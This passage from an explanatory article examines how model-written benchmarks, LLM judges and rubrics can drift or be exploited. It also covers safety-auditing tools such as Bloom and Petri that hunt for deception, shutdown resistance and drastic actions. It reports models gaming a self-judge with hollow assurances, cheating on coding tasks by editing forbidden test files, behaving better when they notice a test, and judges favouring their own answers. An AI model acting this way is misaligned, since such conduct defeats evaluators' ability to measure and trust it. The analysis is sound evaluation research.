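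*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021), by George Dahl and Phang's co-author Samuel Bowman, had objected to the whole approach. It argues that collecting items that current models fail is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good benchmark. Filtering removes items that test what the loop model already does well, even if the benchmark is supposed to cover those skills. It also rewards new models for making different mistakes rather than fewer. In the example above, model B would lead A by 80 points even though it is no better.

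Supporters of adversarial collection had partial answers. The Dynabench paper suggested putting several models in the loop and mixing the collected questions with ordinary ones, which restores some of the lost coverage. Phang and colleagues also consider adversarial tests usable, as long as researchers evaluate a wide range of models and don't use the loop model to measure difficulty.

Adding models to the loop may help less than expected. Suppose that a third model, C, also fails 20% of the items independently, and the screen keeps only the 4% that both A and C fail. The screen now treats A and C alike, since both score zero, but B still scores 80%. Overlap between B's failures and theirs would reduce B's advantage, but a builder can measure that overlap only by running B.

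### A trend that larger models reversed

Selection can also tie items to a whole generation of models. In 2022 and 2023, Ian McKenzie, Ethan Perez and colleagues ran the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. One winning task redefines a familiar symbol, for example by setting π to 462, then asks for its first digit. Larger models were more likely to give the usual answer, 3, instead of 4. Contestants could search for such tasks with public models, such as the GPT-3 family. The organisers then tested the entries on models from Anthropic and DeepMind that the contestants couldn't use, and awarded prizes to 11 of the 99 tasks.

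Jason Wei and colleagues ran the 11 tasks on PaLM, a Google model trained with about five times as much computation as the largest model in the contest. Performance still got worse with size on only four tasks. On six, it fell at first but recovered in the largest models, and on one it rose.

The held-out models protected the contest against quirks of the public ones. But they covered a similar range of sizes, so testing on them couldn't reveal that the trend would reverse beyond that range. The same could happen to an evolved benchmark that separates today's stronger and weaker models well, because its items may depend on a mistake that only models of a certain strength make.

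### Two loop models and a procedure that rewrites itself

MetaBench-Harness selects for difficulty and for a difference between two models in the loop. One is Claude Sonnet 5, which also writes the items and revises the procedure. The other is GPT-5.4, used without extended reasoning.

In the inner loop, Claude turns seed problems from an existing set into as many as a hundred candidate scenarios and narrows them down to ten. It writes tasks for each scenario and a program that checks the answers. This program must accept a correct answer, reject a wrong one and report a badly formatted one before the loop uses it. Both loop models then attempt the tasks, and Claude decides for each scenario whether to develop it further, leave it as it is or replace it.

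In the outer loop, Claude revises the inner loop's instructions. It rates its own proposals on ten criteria, such as difficulty, validity and cost, and applies the ones it prefers. In the coding run it applied 20 of its 23 proposals, so the outer loop involved little selection.

The reward rises with the gap between the scores of the two models in the loop and falls with their average score. Chen and colleagues ran ten rounds starting from CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems, and five rounds starting from AIME 2024, a set of thirty problems from an American mathematics competition for school students.

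In round one of the coding run, Claude scored 30% and GPT-5.4 scored 26%. These scores made the tasks look harder than they were, because 121 of the 180 attempts failed over the format of the answer, such as an explanation around it. The outer loop changed the instructions to require markers around the answer, and the scores rose to 95% and 59% in round two. Rewarding only difficulty would have favoured the faulty instructions, because they lowered the scores. By round ten, Claude scored 84% and GPT-5.4 scored 29%.

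Chen and colleagues tested the evolved problems on three held-out models, DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash, each with and without extended reasoning. On the final coding set, five of the six combinations scored lower than on the original problems, while Kimi without reasoning rose from 69% to 74%. GPT-5.4's own score fell by about half, from 59% to 29%, but DeepSeek without reasoning fell by almost the same proportion, from 74% to 40%. On the mathematics set, all six scores fell, by 37 to 67 percentage points.

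The search therefore found more than faults peculiar to GPT-5.4. But these results don't show that the items still test programming and mathematics, because a held-out model's score can also fall when a task starts to require something else.

### From solving a problem to fooling its checker

One coding seed is a constructive mathematics problem. Given a list of non-zero numbers, the solver has to find a second list such that the products of matching entries add up to zero, within a limit on size. For the list 2, 3, one solution is 3, −2.

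By round five, the model had to find a wrong solution to the original problem that a Python checking program would accept. The task included the program's code, which had a deliberate flaw that made it skip the last entry. By round nine, the flaw appeared only if the list had more than 1,000 entries, an odd number of entries and at least one repeated value.

Finding such flaws is a valuable skill, and the round-nine task may well be a good test of it. But a model could be excellent at competitive programming and poor at finding these flaws, or the reverse. The reward consists of two scores, so it doesn't reflect the change in which skill is tested.

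Across the whole coding set, the evolved tasks put more emphasis on following format instructions. Stricter rules for the answer added difficulty in 91% of them, and 96% required the model to place markers correctly. None required planning a program's running time, which 73% of the original problems had required. In mathematics, 70% of the evolved tasks required an answer in a particular data format, and 90% involved going through combinations. None required deriving a formula, compared with 63% of the original problems.

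One mathematics seed asks how many ways there are to place chips on a five-by-five grid under certain rules until no more will fit (the answer is 902). The final version uses a smaller, three-by-five board but excludes every arrangement that touches one of four marked cells (the answer is 14). It stays closer to its seed than the coding example does.

This kind of drift may be hard to avoid when the seed items are too easy. A strong model has already mastered the skill they test, so the easiest way to lower its score may be to test a different skill. ArenaBencher's judge is meant to prevent this by rejecting versions that depart from the original skill.

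Chen and colleagues checked quality with another model, Claude Opus 5, which judged, yes or no, whether each task was a sensible development of the seed, whether it tested the intended ability, and whether its checker was reliable. In the final round of both runs, 70% of tasks passed all three checks, compared with an average over all rounds of 44% in coding and 49% in mathematics.

The rates fluctuated considerably, although the paper describes steady improvement. The checkers' reliability fell sharply in round eight of the coding run and round four of the mathematics run, then recovered. Stopping the mathematics run one round earlier would have produced a much worse set. Even in the final sets, three tasks in ten failed on at least one criterion.

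The question about intended ability matters most for drift, and the judge's answers to it are the least reliable. The judge passed 78% of the final coding tasks and 80% of the final mathematics tasks on this question, but human checkers agreed with it only 68% of the time on a sample. Two people who each said yes to 78% of tasks at random would agree on 66% of them. If the sample included earlier rounds with lower pass rates, chance agreement would be lower and 68% might mean somewhat more, but it is still weak support. The judge's instructions also don't tie the intended ability to the seed, so the task about fooling a checker could pass.

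### Does the model that writes the items benefit?

The AIME results could mean that writing the items helped Claude, though Chen and colleagues don't offer this interpretation. The table shows how many of thirty problems each model solved. The three held-out models used extended reasoning.

| Model | Role | Original problems | Final problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Writes items; loop model | 22 | 19 |
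| GPT-5.4 | Loop model | 2 | 3 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | Held out | 27 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Held out | 27 | 10 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Held out | 25 | 5 |

Claude solved fewer of the original problems than any of the held-out reasoning models, but more of the final ones. The number it solved fell by three, while the others' fell by between 11 and 20.

Two rules of the loop could contribute to this. In mathematics, the loop rejects a problem if Claude can't write a program that reproduces the expected answer. This guards against wrong answer keys, but it also removes sound problems that Claude can't solve. Under the other rule, a scenario counts as healthy if the loop models' average score is between 25% and 65%. A scenario that Claude always solves and GPT-5.4 never does has an average of 50%, so it counts as healthy even though the gap is as large as possible. A scenario that both always fail has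 an average of zero, so it doesn't. The rules therefore favour problems that are too hard for GPT-5.4 but not for Claude.

But there are other possible explanations. Claude Sonnet 5 is newer than the held-out models and may be better at unfamiliar mathematics. AIME 2024 has been public for more than two years, so the older models may have scored high on it partly because they had memorized some of the problems. In that case the final problems, which are new, would give the more accurate ranking.

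The loop models and the held-out models may also have been tested under different conditions. GPT-5.4 solved only 2 of the original problems, while the held-out models solved between 20 and 25 even without extended reasoning. That is odd for a model from March 2026 and suggests that something lowered the loop models' scores. If it also lowered Claude's score on the original problems, Claude's rise past the others is overstated. Claude's score on the final problems comes from the last round of the search, not from a new run alongside the held-out models.

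The held-out models could use at most 32,000 tokens (roughly, pieces of words) per answer. Kimi's answers to the final mathematics problems averaged 28,982 tokens, so it probably reached the limit on some of them, which could account for part of its decline. Chen and colleagues treat the longer answers as evidence that the problems require more reasoning, which may also be true. They mention a 16,000-token limit within the loop but don't make clear whether it applied to the loop models or only to Claude as a writer. If it applied to both loop models, Claude did better despite a lower limit.

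Thirty problems is also a small sample, and they come from about ten scenarios, so they are not fully independent. Claude led Kimi by three problems. In a separate comparison, Chen and colleagues report that Kimi scored 54% on the evolved problems, with a spread of 22 points either way, which easily includes Claude's 63%. Claude's lead over DeepSeek and Gemini is harder to attribute to chance.

The coding results show no such change of order. Kimi with reasoning came first and Claude second on both the original and the final set, although Kimi's lead shrank from 10 points to about 1. Claude's score stayed at 84%, while the three held-out reasoning models' scores fell by 2, 8 and 21 points. Overall, the results are consistent with an advantage for the item writer but don't establish one. Repeating the run with Kimi as the writer and the same two loop models would test this fairly directly.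 If the advantage then moved to Kimi, writing the items would be the likely cause.

A tournament in which every model writes questions offers more direct evidence. Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown (2025), in *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval*, had six models write short programs and ask each other what the programs would output. Running a program gives the correct answer, so the answer key doesn't depend on the reasoning of the model that wrote the question. The models were told they were competing and would earn points for valid questions and correct answers.

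Gould and colleagues then kept a question only if the model that wrote it answered it correctly more than 55% of the time. Among the remaining questions, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Haiku 3 and Claude Sonnet 4 each did best, relative to the other models, on the ones it had written. Claude Sonnet 3.5 came close. None of Claude Haiku 3.5's questions met the 55% threshold.

Gould and colleagues present this as evidence that models can write questions that favour themselves, but the filter alone could produce much of the effect. Suppose six equally able models can each answer a random half of all questions. If the builder keeps only the questions that the writer can answer, the writer scores 100% on them and the others score 50%, even if the writer did nothing to favour itself when writing them. The result still matters in practice because loops often require the generator to solve its own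 items, as MetaBench-Harness does in mathematics.

The tournament's overall ranking was fairly robust. Questions from four weaker models were enough to separate Sonnet 3.5 from Sonnet 4, and the order hardly changed when these two joined and wrote their own questions. Perhaps the writers' advantages roughly cancelled out because every model wrote questions. But four of the six models came from Anthropic, so the cancellation would be incomplete if related models share strengths. MetaBench-Harness has only one writer, so no other writers offset its advantage.

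BenchHarness, a system that builds benchmarks on request from existing datasets, also uses a single model to write its items. Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once*, used GPT-6.1-Sol to build 16 benchmarks, then tested it and 15 other models on the seven that combine images and text. GPT-6.1-Sol came first on five, tied for first on one and came second on the other. It may well be the best of the 16 models, so these results don't show that writing the items gave it an advantage. Still, the ranking at the top deserves some caution, especially on the set about artworks, where the margin is only half a point.

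Xiong and colleagues already have most of what they would need to test whether items favour the model that wrote them. To compare item quality, they had four models from different developers build versions of three of the benchmarks. If they tested these four models on each other's versions, any advantage for the writer would show up along the diagonal of the resulting table, where each model answers its own items. With 200 items per version, this comparison would be much less noisy than the AIME one.

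### Finding a weakness or ranking models

Aiming items at one model is legitimate when the purpose is to learn about that model. BenchHarness can optionally do this. One of its agents examines the items a model got wrong, checks that their reference answers are valid, and compares the remaining mistakes with the model's correct answers to similar items. The agent then writes a short account of what seems to cause the errors. The system uses this account to build new items from the same source material, and the same model takes the new test under the original settings.

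Suppose a model fails several questions in which two people speak at once, and the agent concludes that the model loses track when the voices are similar. If the model also fails on new recordings with similar voices but succeeds when the voices differ, the explanation is probably right. If it does equally well on both, the first failures may have been due to chance or another cause. The model's score on the new items tests the explanation, but it doesn't estimate how often the model fails in general, because the builder looked for places where it would fail.

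One model's weakness may be common to many. In *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation* (2025), one language model writes questions designed to expose another's weaknesses. Questions aimed at strong models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, were generally hard for weaker ones too, such as Llama 3.1 70B. This suggests that the search usually found something difficult and not just a quirk of the target.

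An exception came from a test of whether a model's forecasts are consistent with each other. Questions aimed at o1-mini, which did well on standard benchmarks, were much easier than those aimed at generally weaker models. The paper's explanation is that o1-mini is a poor forecaster, so the search didn't need hard questions to make it fail. A loop model's overall reputation is therefore a poor guide to how hard the resulting items will be on a particular subject.

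Ranking models has a stricter requirement than diagnosing them, because the item selection must treat every model the same way. For example, models A and B would have swapped ranks if the builder had filtered items against B instead of A.

One remedy is to give every model an equal part in writing and selecting the items, as in the tournament. Another is to rank only held-out models. *SecProbe* (2026), a test of how well coding agents deal with security flaws, uses six models to build its tasks and fixes the set before running three others. The three can be compared with each other, but comparing them with the six remains doubtful.

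Excluding a model from the loop may not be enough to keep the loop from affecting its rank. In Phang and colleagues' experiments, the tested models and loop models were trained separately for the task, but sharing a pretrained model with a loop model was enough to lower a tested model's rank. Many current models are trained partly on other models' outputs, which could create similar resemblances, and developers don't always disclose this. A builder who doesn't know how the models are related can at least report separate scores for the generator, the other loop models, their known relatives and all other models.

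## What goes wrong when a language model does the scoring?

A short program can check the answer to the stair problem, but not whether a reply would comfort a grieving person or whether a model has encouraged a user's delusion. Loops that search for such items use a language model as the judge, so the search can exploit the judge's mistakes.

A model judge is easier to exploit than a fixed answer key. The key for the stair problem accepts only one number, however confidently a response argues for 63. A judge reads the whole response, so length, tone or a familiar layout can change the score without any change in substance. The judge may also make the same mistakes as the generator, particularly when one model does both jobs. In ArenaBencher, GPT-4o does both, so if it misreads a condition while writing an item, it may well misread it again while checking.

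How a search exploits a judge depends on what the judge grades. If the judge grades a loop model's responses, it affects an item's fitness indirectly. An item gains when the judge wrongly rejects good answers in a search for hard items, or wrongly flags innocent ones in a search for bad behaviour. If the judge grades the validity or realism of the item itself, the generator can influence the verdict directly through the text it writes. Some loops also revise the judge's rubric, its written list of criteria, so the search can change the standard as well as the items.

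### Evidence from training

The closest direct evidence comes from training models, not from searching for test items. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small language model on GSM8K's word problems without using the answers. After the model generated each solution, the same model, with its current weights, was given the problem, the solution and the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability it assigned to "Yes".

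At first, this raised accuracy from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as training with the real answers. But when Rentschler and Roberts continued training far beyond that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled with empty assurances that the answer was the only logical one, or repeated the answer many times.

A panel of judges didn't prevent the collapse. Rentschler and Roberts averaged the verdicts of four models from different developers. This made the reward smoother, but accuracy still fell in the end. The trained model had found phrasings that most of the panel accepted, and averaging couldn't remove mistakes the judges shared.

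Known answers helped much more. Giving the judge the correct answer for 10% of the problems kept accuracy stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. The logarithm in the reward may explain why so few were enough. Suppose that, without the answer, the judge gives an honest solution a 90% chance of being correct and a hollow but confident one 99%. The hollow solution's reward is then higher by ln 0.99 − ln 0.90, or about 0.1. With the answer, the judge might give the hollow solution 0.1% and a correct one 99%, so the hollow one's reward is lower by 6.9. Averaged over all problems, known answers on 1% of them lower the hollow style's reward by about 0.07, which nearly cancels its gain of 0.09 on the rest. At 10%, the reduction is 0.69. If the reward were the plain probability, it would take known answers on about 8% of the problems to cancel the gain.

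Knowing the answers to a small share of items may help an item search less than it helps training. Training changes a single model, so a penalty on a few problems can alter its behaviour on all of them. In a search, rejecting an item after a hand check removes only that item, unless the generator learns from the rejection and stops writing similar ones.

In self-play systems, where a model trains on questions it writes itself, the answer keys can become less accurate as the questions get harder. In *R-Zero* (2025), one copy of a model writes mathematics questions and another learns to solve them. The writer's reward is highest when about half of the solver's repeated answers to a question match its most common answer, which serves as the key. Over three rounds, the questions became harder and the share of correct keys fell from about 79% to about 63%, judged against GPT-4o's answers. The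 solver still improved on standard mathematics tests, so a model can learn from partly wrong keys, but a benchmark with about 37% wrong keys would be much harder to defend.

Both results concern models that learn from every score. They make it plausible that a generator with access to a judge's scores would drift in the same way, but they don't show how many rounds that would take.

### Rubrics that reward impossible claims

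A detailed rubric should leave the judge less room to reward tone and length, but a rubric can contain mistakes, as an answer key can, and builders increasingly have language models write the rubrics too. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested model-written rubrics on 169 tasks that demand a conclusion their evidence doesn't support. One task asks for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the supplied documents report no trials on preventing infection. Claude Sonnet reasoned that no trials meant no effect, and wrote a rubric that gave full marks on that point for 0.0%. An answer of 0.0% then scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer that explained why nobody could derive the number scored 36.

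For each task, one model writes a rubric, and Claude Opus 5 reads it and writes an answer designed to score well. Claude Haiku 4.5 then uses the rubric to grade this answer and a prepared honest one. Each task also has a certificate, which lists permitted and prohibited claims. The rubric fails if the designed answer scores at least as high as the honest one and Opus 5 decides that it makes a claim the certificate prohibits. Qin and colleagues tested eleven rubric writers on 150 tasks, and on 45 tasks they had selected because the rubrics of at least two of three reference models failed.

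| Rubric writer | Failures on 150 unselected tasks | Failures on 45 selected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 8% | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 26% | 82% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 98% |

Selection increased the failure rates and changed how the rubric writers ranked. GPT-5.4-mini's rubrics failed most often on the unselected tasks, and Haiku's on the selected ones. A crude rule that rewards decisive answers failed on 64% of the selected tasks, and seven of the eleven writers did worse than that.

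Rubrics based on the certificates never failed on the selected tasks. This is a useful check on the set-up but weak evidence that good rubrics are safe, because the same certificates decide what counts as a violation. The rates also depend heavily on the model that checks for violations. For one writer, Qin and colleagues kept the 45 rubrics, answers and scores fixed and changed only how the violation check was set up. The failure rate was 33%, 76% and 67% under the three set-ups. A builder who used only one of them would not have seen how much the rate depends on that choice.

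### A rubric that evolves

In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) let a program extend the rubric itself. The rubric covers emotional support, where people often disagree about what makes a good reply. They wrote nine dimensions by hand, such as whether a model holds back advice when someone only wants to be heard, and removed two that largely duplicated others. The program then developed the remaining seven in a loop.

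In each generation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposes three changes, each of which adds a dimension, adds a training scenario or drops a dimension. The program keeps the best proposal if it raises

F = discrimination × reliability × out-of-sample transfer × orthogonality.

Each term lies between 0 and 1. Reliability here means how stable the scores are when the judge repeats its grading. Out-of-sample transfer means how well the results carry over to a type of scenario outside the training bank, and orthogonality means how little the dimensions overlap. The loop stops after four generations in a row without improvement.

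The search ran for 11 generations, with 7 accepted changes and 4 rollbacks, and the rubric grew from seven dimensions to eleven. Given the stopping rule, the rollbacks must have been the last four generations, so each of the first seven produced an improvement. Luck could have contributed. If no proposal made any real difference and the program rescored the existing rubric each generation, the best of three proposals would still win 75% of the time, and would win seven times in a row in 13% of searches. If the existing rubric kept its old score, seven wins in a row would be almost impossible by luck alone.

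In a separate audit of such gains, Huang and colleagues compared 40 possible dimensions: the nine original ones and 31 others. The gains from adding dimensions looked about eight times as large on the data used to choose them as on fresh data, where no addition separated models better than the seven did. In the normal model of selection, an eightfold exaggeration means a reliability of one eighth, so seven-eighths of the variation in apparent gains would be error. The figure doesn't apply directly to the 11 generations, whose fitness includes a term for transfer. But the loop measured transfer on the same type of scenario each time, for up to 33 proposals. Data used in every round of selection become part of the fitness and can no longer serve as an independent check.

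In the audit, none of the four new dimensions improved discrimination. Part of what they added was orthogonality, which rose from 0.32 to 0.43.

A fitness score that multiplies its terms can still rise when one term falls, if another rises enough. Huang and colleagues therefore claim too much when they call their fitness anti-gaming because no term in a product can be inflated by sacrificing another. In their own example, Sonnet 4.6 proposed in six generations to drop the dimension on holding back advice, which would have raised orthogonality. The program rejected the change because discrimination and transfer would have fallen by more, but it would have accepted if the gain in orthogonality had been large enough.

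A bigger gap is that no term in the fitness measures whether a dimension is relevant to emotional support. Suppose Sonnet 4.6 had proposed a dimension for how often a reply uses the person's name. Models probably differ in this habit, a judge can count names reliably, the difference should carry over to new scenarios, and no other dimension covers it. The proposal could do well on all four terms and still measure little of the quality of the support. The search did reject one fashionable but unhelpful dimension, about expressing uncertainty, all five times Sonnet 4.6 proposed it. So the fitness can screen out some poor proposals, but only those that lower one of its terms.

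Sonnet 4.6 is also the main judge, and it wrote the scenarios for four of the seven subject areas. If its standard for good support is wrong, it can propose a dimension that reflects the error and then grade by it consistently. The reliability term in Huang and colleagues' search wouldn't reveal this, because it compares only repeated gradings by the same judge. Yet they found that scores varied about 15 times as much between different judges (1.44) as between repeated runs of one judge (0.095), and concluded that builders should use several different judges.

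Two judges from other developers were brought in afterwards, and their scores on the grown rubric agreed moderately well with Sonnet 4.6's (a correlation of about 0.65). The paper's main finding is that GPT-5 held back advice much less than GPT-4.1, and that a single instruction to listen restored the behaviour. By Sonnet 4.6's grading, the instruction raised the score by 3.46 points. The other two judges also found a gain, but it was less than half as large (1.67 and 1.50 points).

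The judges' scores agree only weakly with people's ratings. On 64 real support conversations, their rank correlation with the participants' own ratings was about 0.40, and only 0.15 by a measure that handles tied ratings better. Huang and colleagues reply that human ratings can't settle the matter because people barely agree with each other on such questions either (about 0.45). Low agreement among people does limit what their ratings can show, but it doesn't make the judges right. On real support conversations, Sonnet 4.6 agreed with three other judges at 0.75 to 0.85, which could mean that models assess support more consistently than people do, or that they share the same habits.

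### When the standard moves

When the items and the rubric change together, it's unclear why scores changed. If the average score rises from 3.0 to 3.8 over three rounds, the later items may be better, or the later rubric may be more lenient.

*ELMES+* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a system for testing how well models teach, addresses this problem. It writes questions with answers, has a judge grade them, and then revises both the writing instructions and the grading rubric. After the first round, it freezes a small set of questions and answers and grades them again under each later rubric. If the frozen set's score rose from 3.0 to 3.6 in the example above, about 0.6 of the 0.8-point rise would come from the rubric change, assuming the change affected old and new material alike.

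ELMES+ has two other safeguards. The program stops when scores level off, and it returns to an earlier version if a later one scores worse. The second safeguard may work against the frozen set, because the program defines the best version as the one with the highest average score, and a more lenient rubric raises that average. A version with justifiably stricter criteria would score worse, and the program might undo the change.

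The same system gives a clear example of a judge favouring its own answers. In one tutoring task, Gemini 2.5 Pro misunderstood the problem. Other judges marked it down for this, but Gemini gave itself 4.01 out of 5, above the human experts' fairly generous 3.94. Liu and colleagues also found that model judges' repeated scores varied far less than people's, which helps with reproducing results but also means that a judge can make the same mistake consistently.

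*GrowLoop* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) ties its standard for how human-like a conversation sounds to expert ratings from outside the loop. Three experts rated replies as fatal, poor or good, and the program revised its rubric to bring a judge's verdicts closer to theirs on 200 replies that all three had rated the same. Agreement reached 86%, but it is probably lower on new replies, because the rubric was revised using these 200. On a later set of 712 replies, the experts agreed unanimously on only 51%, and for the rest *GrowLoop* requires only that the judge's verdict be reasonable.

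The other outside reference is a ranking of four models, taken from public benchmarks. The program accepts a set of test conversations only if the four models' scores mostly reproduce that ranking, with a clear gap between adjacent models. This limits how far the scale can drift, but the finished test can hardly contradict the ranking. If GPT-5 is worse than GPT-4.1 at holding back advice, a loop that requires newer or generally stronger models to score higher would tend to discard the conversations that show it.

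Lin and colleagues tested only one full round in which the rubric and the conversations each changed the other. They leave frozen anchor sets and rollback over many rounds to future work. GrowLoop is therefore a plausible way to keep the standard steady, but there is little evidence yet on whether it does.

The Red Queen Gödel Machine, a system by Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues that evolves AI agents rather than test items, uses a stricter procedure. It keeps every judge fixed between checkpoints. At a checkpoint, a new judge can replace the old one only if, by a cautious estimate that allows for chance, it does better on a fixed set of examples with known answers. The system then deletes every score the old judge gave. When the researchers kept those scores in a comparison run, a new judge barely changed the ranking, because the search was still relying on the old judge's scores.

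Deleting scores means running many candidates again, so each interval between checkpoints is twice as long as the one before. This way, total computation grows only in proportion to the length of the search. Item search could copy this procedure fairly easily, but it needs a set of examples with known answers, and the judge can only improve on qualities that those examples measure. Iacob and colleagues also report that one judge accepted 64% of the research papers that one of their evolved agents wrote, while another accepted 1%.

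### Searching for bad behaviour

Safety researchers often want scenarios in which a model might deceive a user or resist being shut down. Such behaviour is rare in ordinary use, so researchers can find it much faster with a program that writes scenarios than by waiting for it to occur.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes one such program from the AI company Anthropic. A researcher describes a behaviour and can add examples. One agent works out how the behaviour could appear, and a second writes detailed scenarios, including the simulated user and the tested model's instructions. A third conducts the conversation, inventing the users' messages and any tool results. A judge then scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears, and Bloom reports the share that score 7 or more.

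Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) explores more broadly. It started with 111 seeds, short instructions that each describe a situation to investigate. An auditor model turns a seed into a conversation, can go back and try another path, and passes the result to a judge. Petri later moved to the non-profit Meridian Labs, and Anthropic has integrated Bloom with Petri.

Neither Petri nor Bloom normally generates new scenarios from the highest-scoring ones, so neither is a full generate-score-select loop, but both can still involve selection. A Bloom conversation continues until the behaviour appears or the turns run out. If a model had a 10% chance of showing the behaviour on each of five turns, it would do so in 41% of conversations. People also select when they prepare the scenarios. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) advises people writing seed scenarios to try drafts on a few models, including older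 ones that misbehave more readily, and to drop ideas unlikely to give an informative result. This is a good way to find problems, but it also raises the rate at which they appear.

Both tools also try to keep scenarios realistic, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. In Bloom, the judge rates each conversation for lack of realism, invalidity and signs that the model noticed the test, and researchers can discard conversations with high ratings. In one experiment on whether models favour themselves, discarding them slightly raised the measured rate of self-favouring. But this filter depends partly on the model's response. If a model behaves well whenever it notices a test, discarding those conversations removes some of its good behaviour. Any resulting increase in the measured rate may better reflect how the model acts when it doesn't suspect a test, or it may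 only be an effect of the filtering.

In Petri, a separate model reads each message from the auditor before the tested model sees it and asks for a rewrite if the message seems implausible. Together with rewritten seeds, this check made Claude models say they were in a test less often, by a median of 47%. The two changes also lowered the rate of unrequested drastic actions for several models. Anthropic read the transcripts and concluded that the drop in drastic actions was probably because the more natural scenarios hid the opportunity for misconduct so well that some models missed it, which a judge would record as better behaviour.

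In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measure realism by showing a judge an audit and a real conversation and asking it to pick the real one. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would pick the audit half the time. In scenarios that tempt a model to cheat on a programming task, the judge picked the audit only 4.6% of the time. This rose to 32.8% when the auditor could use system prompts, tools and code from real deployments, and the rate of cheating didn't change significantly.

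The judge in these comparisons is itself biased. When Kissane and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 two real conversations, it tended to pick the one with a harmful request as the test. It also confidently labelled some real conversations as tests when it saw them alone. A loop that kept only scenarios this judge rated realistic would lose kinds of harmful requests that real users make, which a safety test needs. Some newer auditing methods write several versions of each message and keep the one a model rates most realistic, so they select directly on this kind of judgment.

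Language-model judges may also prefer items that models wrote. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues published a collection of questions about risky tendencies, some written by people and some by a language model. Claude 3 Haiku chose the power-seeking option in about a quarter of the human-written questions on power-seeking, but in nearly nine out of ten of the model-written ones. The two sets differ in topic and formality, and both contain errors such as missing answer options, so neither is clearly the right standard. A language-model judge rated the model-written questions somewhat higher on average. A search that followed such ratings would favour the kinds of questions models tend to write, which could change the measured rate of power-seeking.

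### From a flag to a rate in use

A high score from a judge is weaker evidence that a model misbehaved when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a program writes 10,000 scenarios and the tested model misbehaves in 20 of them. The judge catches 18 of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others, or about 100. Only about 15% of the flagged scenarios then show real misbehaviour. If the builder keeps all the flagged scenarios as a benchmark, the model's recorded misbehaviour rate on it is 100%, and running the same judge again may repeat many of its mistakes.

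Gupta and colleagues graded 40 conversations by hand and compared their scores with those from Bloom. With Claude Opus 4.1 as the judge, the rank correlation was 0.86, and agreement was closest at the top and bottom of the scale. In another test, they instructed models to show ten odd behaviours, and Bloom distinguished the instructed models from ordinary ones for nine of them. On the tenth, self-promotion, the ordinary model promoted itself just as much. This is good evidence that the scores reflect real differences in behaviour. But the 40 conversations cover 12 behaviours and are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. Even if all of them had been innocent and the judge had flagged none, the true rate could still be as high as 7%.

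Builders can sometimes replace the judge's opinion with a record of what happened. In the programming audits, the tested model was explicitly told not to edit certain test files. A program could search the recorded commands for edits to those files, and a person would only need to review unclear cases. No such record exists for flattery or emotional manipulation, so people have to read a sample of the flagged conversations, and preferably some unflagged ones too.

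Even if every verdict is correct, the misbehavior rate on selected scenarios doesn't measure how often the model misbehaves in use. The rate in use weights the misbehavior rate in each situation by how often that situation occurs. Suppose a model misbehaves in 60% of a benchmark's scenarios. Such situations would add 0.006 percentage points to the rate in use if they made up one in 10,000 real conversations, and 0.6 points if they made up one in 100. The benchmark score would be 60% in both cases, because the search selects scenarios without accounting for how common they are.

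Anthropic's Petri 2.0 warns that its absolute scores depend on how many seeds could bring out a given behaviour, which it calls "largely arbitrary", and recommends comparing models with each other instead. Comparisons are safer but can also change with the set-up. When Gupta and colleagues changed how much reasoning the models running the evaluation could use, the ranking of models for self-favouring changed considerably, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 remained the least biased. In a separate experiment, the choice of model to conduct the conversations mattered even more. The scores of a model instructed to grow ever more enthusiastic and an ordinary one differed by about six points out of ten when Opus 4.1 led the conversations, and by about one when GPT-5 did.

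## How should items be piloted and promoted?

The items that a search returns are still only candidates. A careful builder takes them into a benchmark in six steps:

1. **Candidate.** The loop stops, and the builder collects its best items with their keys and a record of which parents and prompts each one came from.
2. **Validity check.** A person or program other than the generator checks that each question has one answer and that the key gives it.
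3. **Pilot.** Several models attempt the remaining items, more than once each.
4. **Promotion.** A rule that the builder wrote before the pilot decides which items go in.
5. **Freezing.** The builder fixes the text, the keys and the grading code, and gives the set a version number.
6. **Retirement.** Later on, the builder removes items that leak, turn out to be faulty or no longer separate any models.

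The validity check comes before the pilot because a pilot can't detect a wrong answer key when the stronger model gives the same wrong answer, like the 63 in the stair problem.

### Trial questions in live exams

Exam boards have long worked this way. The digital SAT, an American college entrance test, has 98 questions, including eight unscored trial questions. Test takers can't tell which ones these are, so they try equally hard on all of them. If a trial question performs poorly, the board drops it without affecting anyone's score.

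The board judges a trial question by a few standard statistics. The simplest is the share of people who answer it correctly. Many boards want this to be between about 0.2 and 0.9, since a question that nearly everyone passes or fails gives little information about them. Another is the item-total correlation, which measures how closely success on the question tracks the score on the rest of the test. Textbooks usually recommend at least 0.2 and call 0.3 or more good. A negative value, like negative discrimination, suggests that the answer key is wrong.

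Boards with enough data also fit the discrimination formula from item response theory. They typically look for a difficulty b between −3 and 3 and a discrimination a between about 0.5 and 2, with abilities scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. All these thresholds are conventions and vary between boards.

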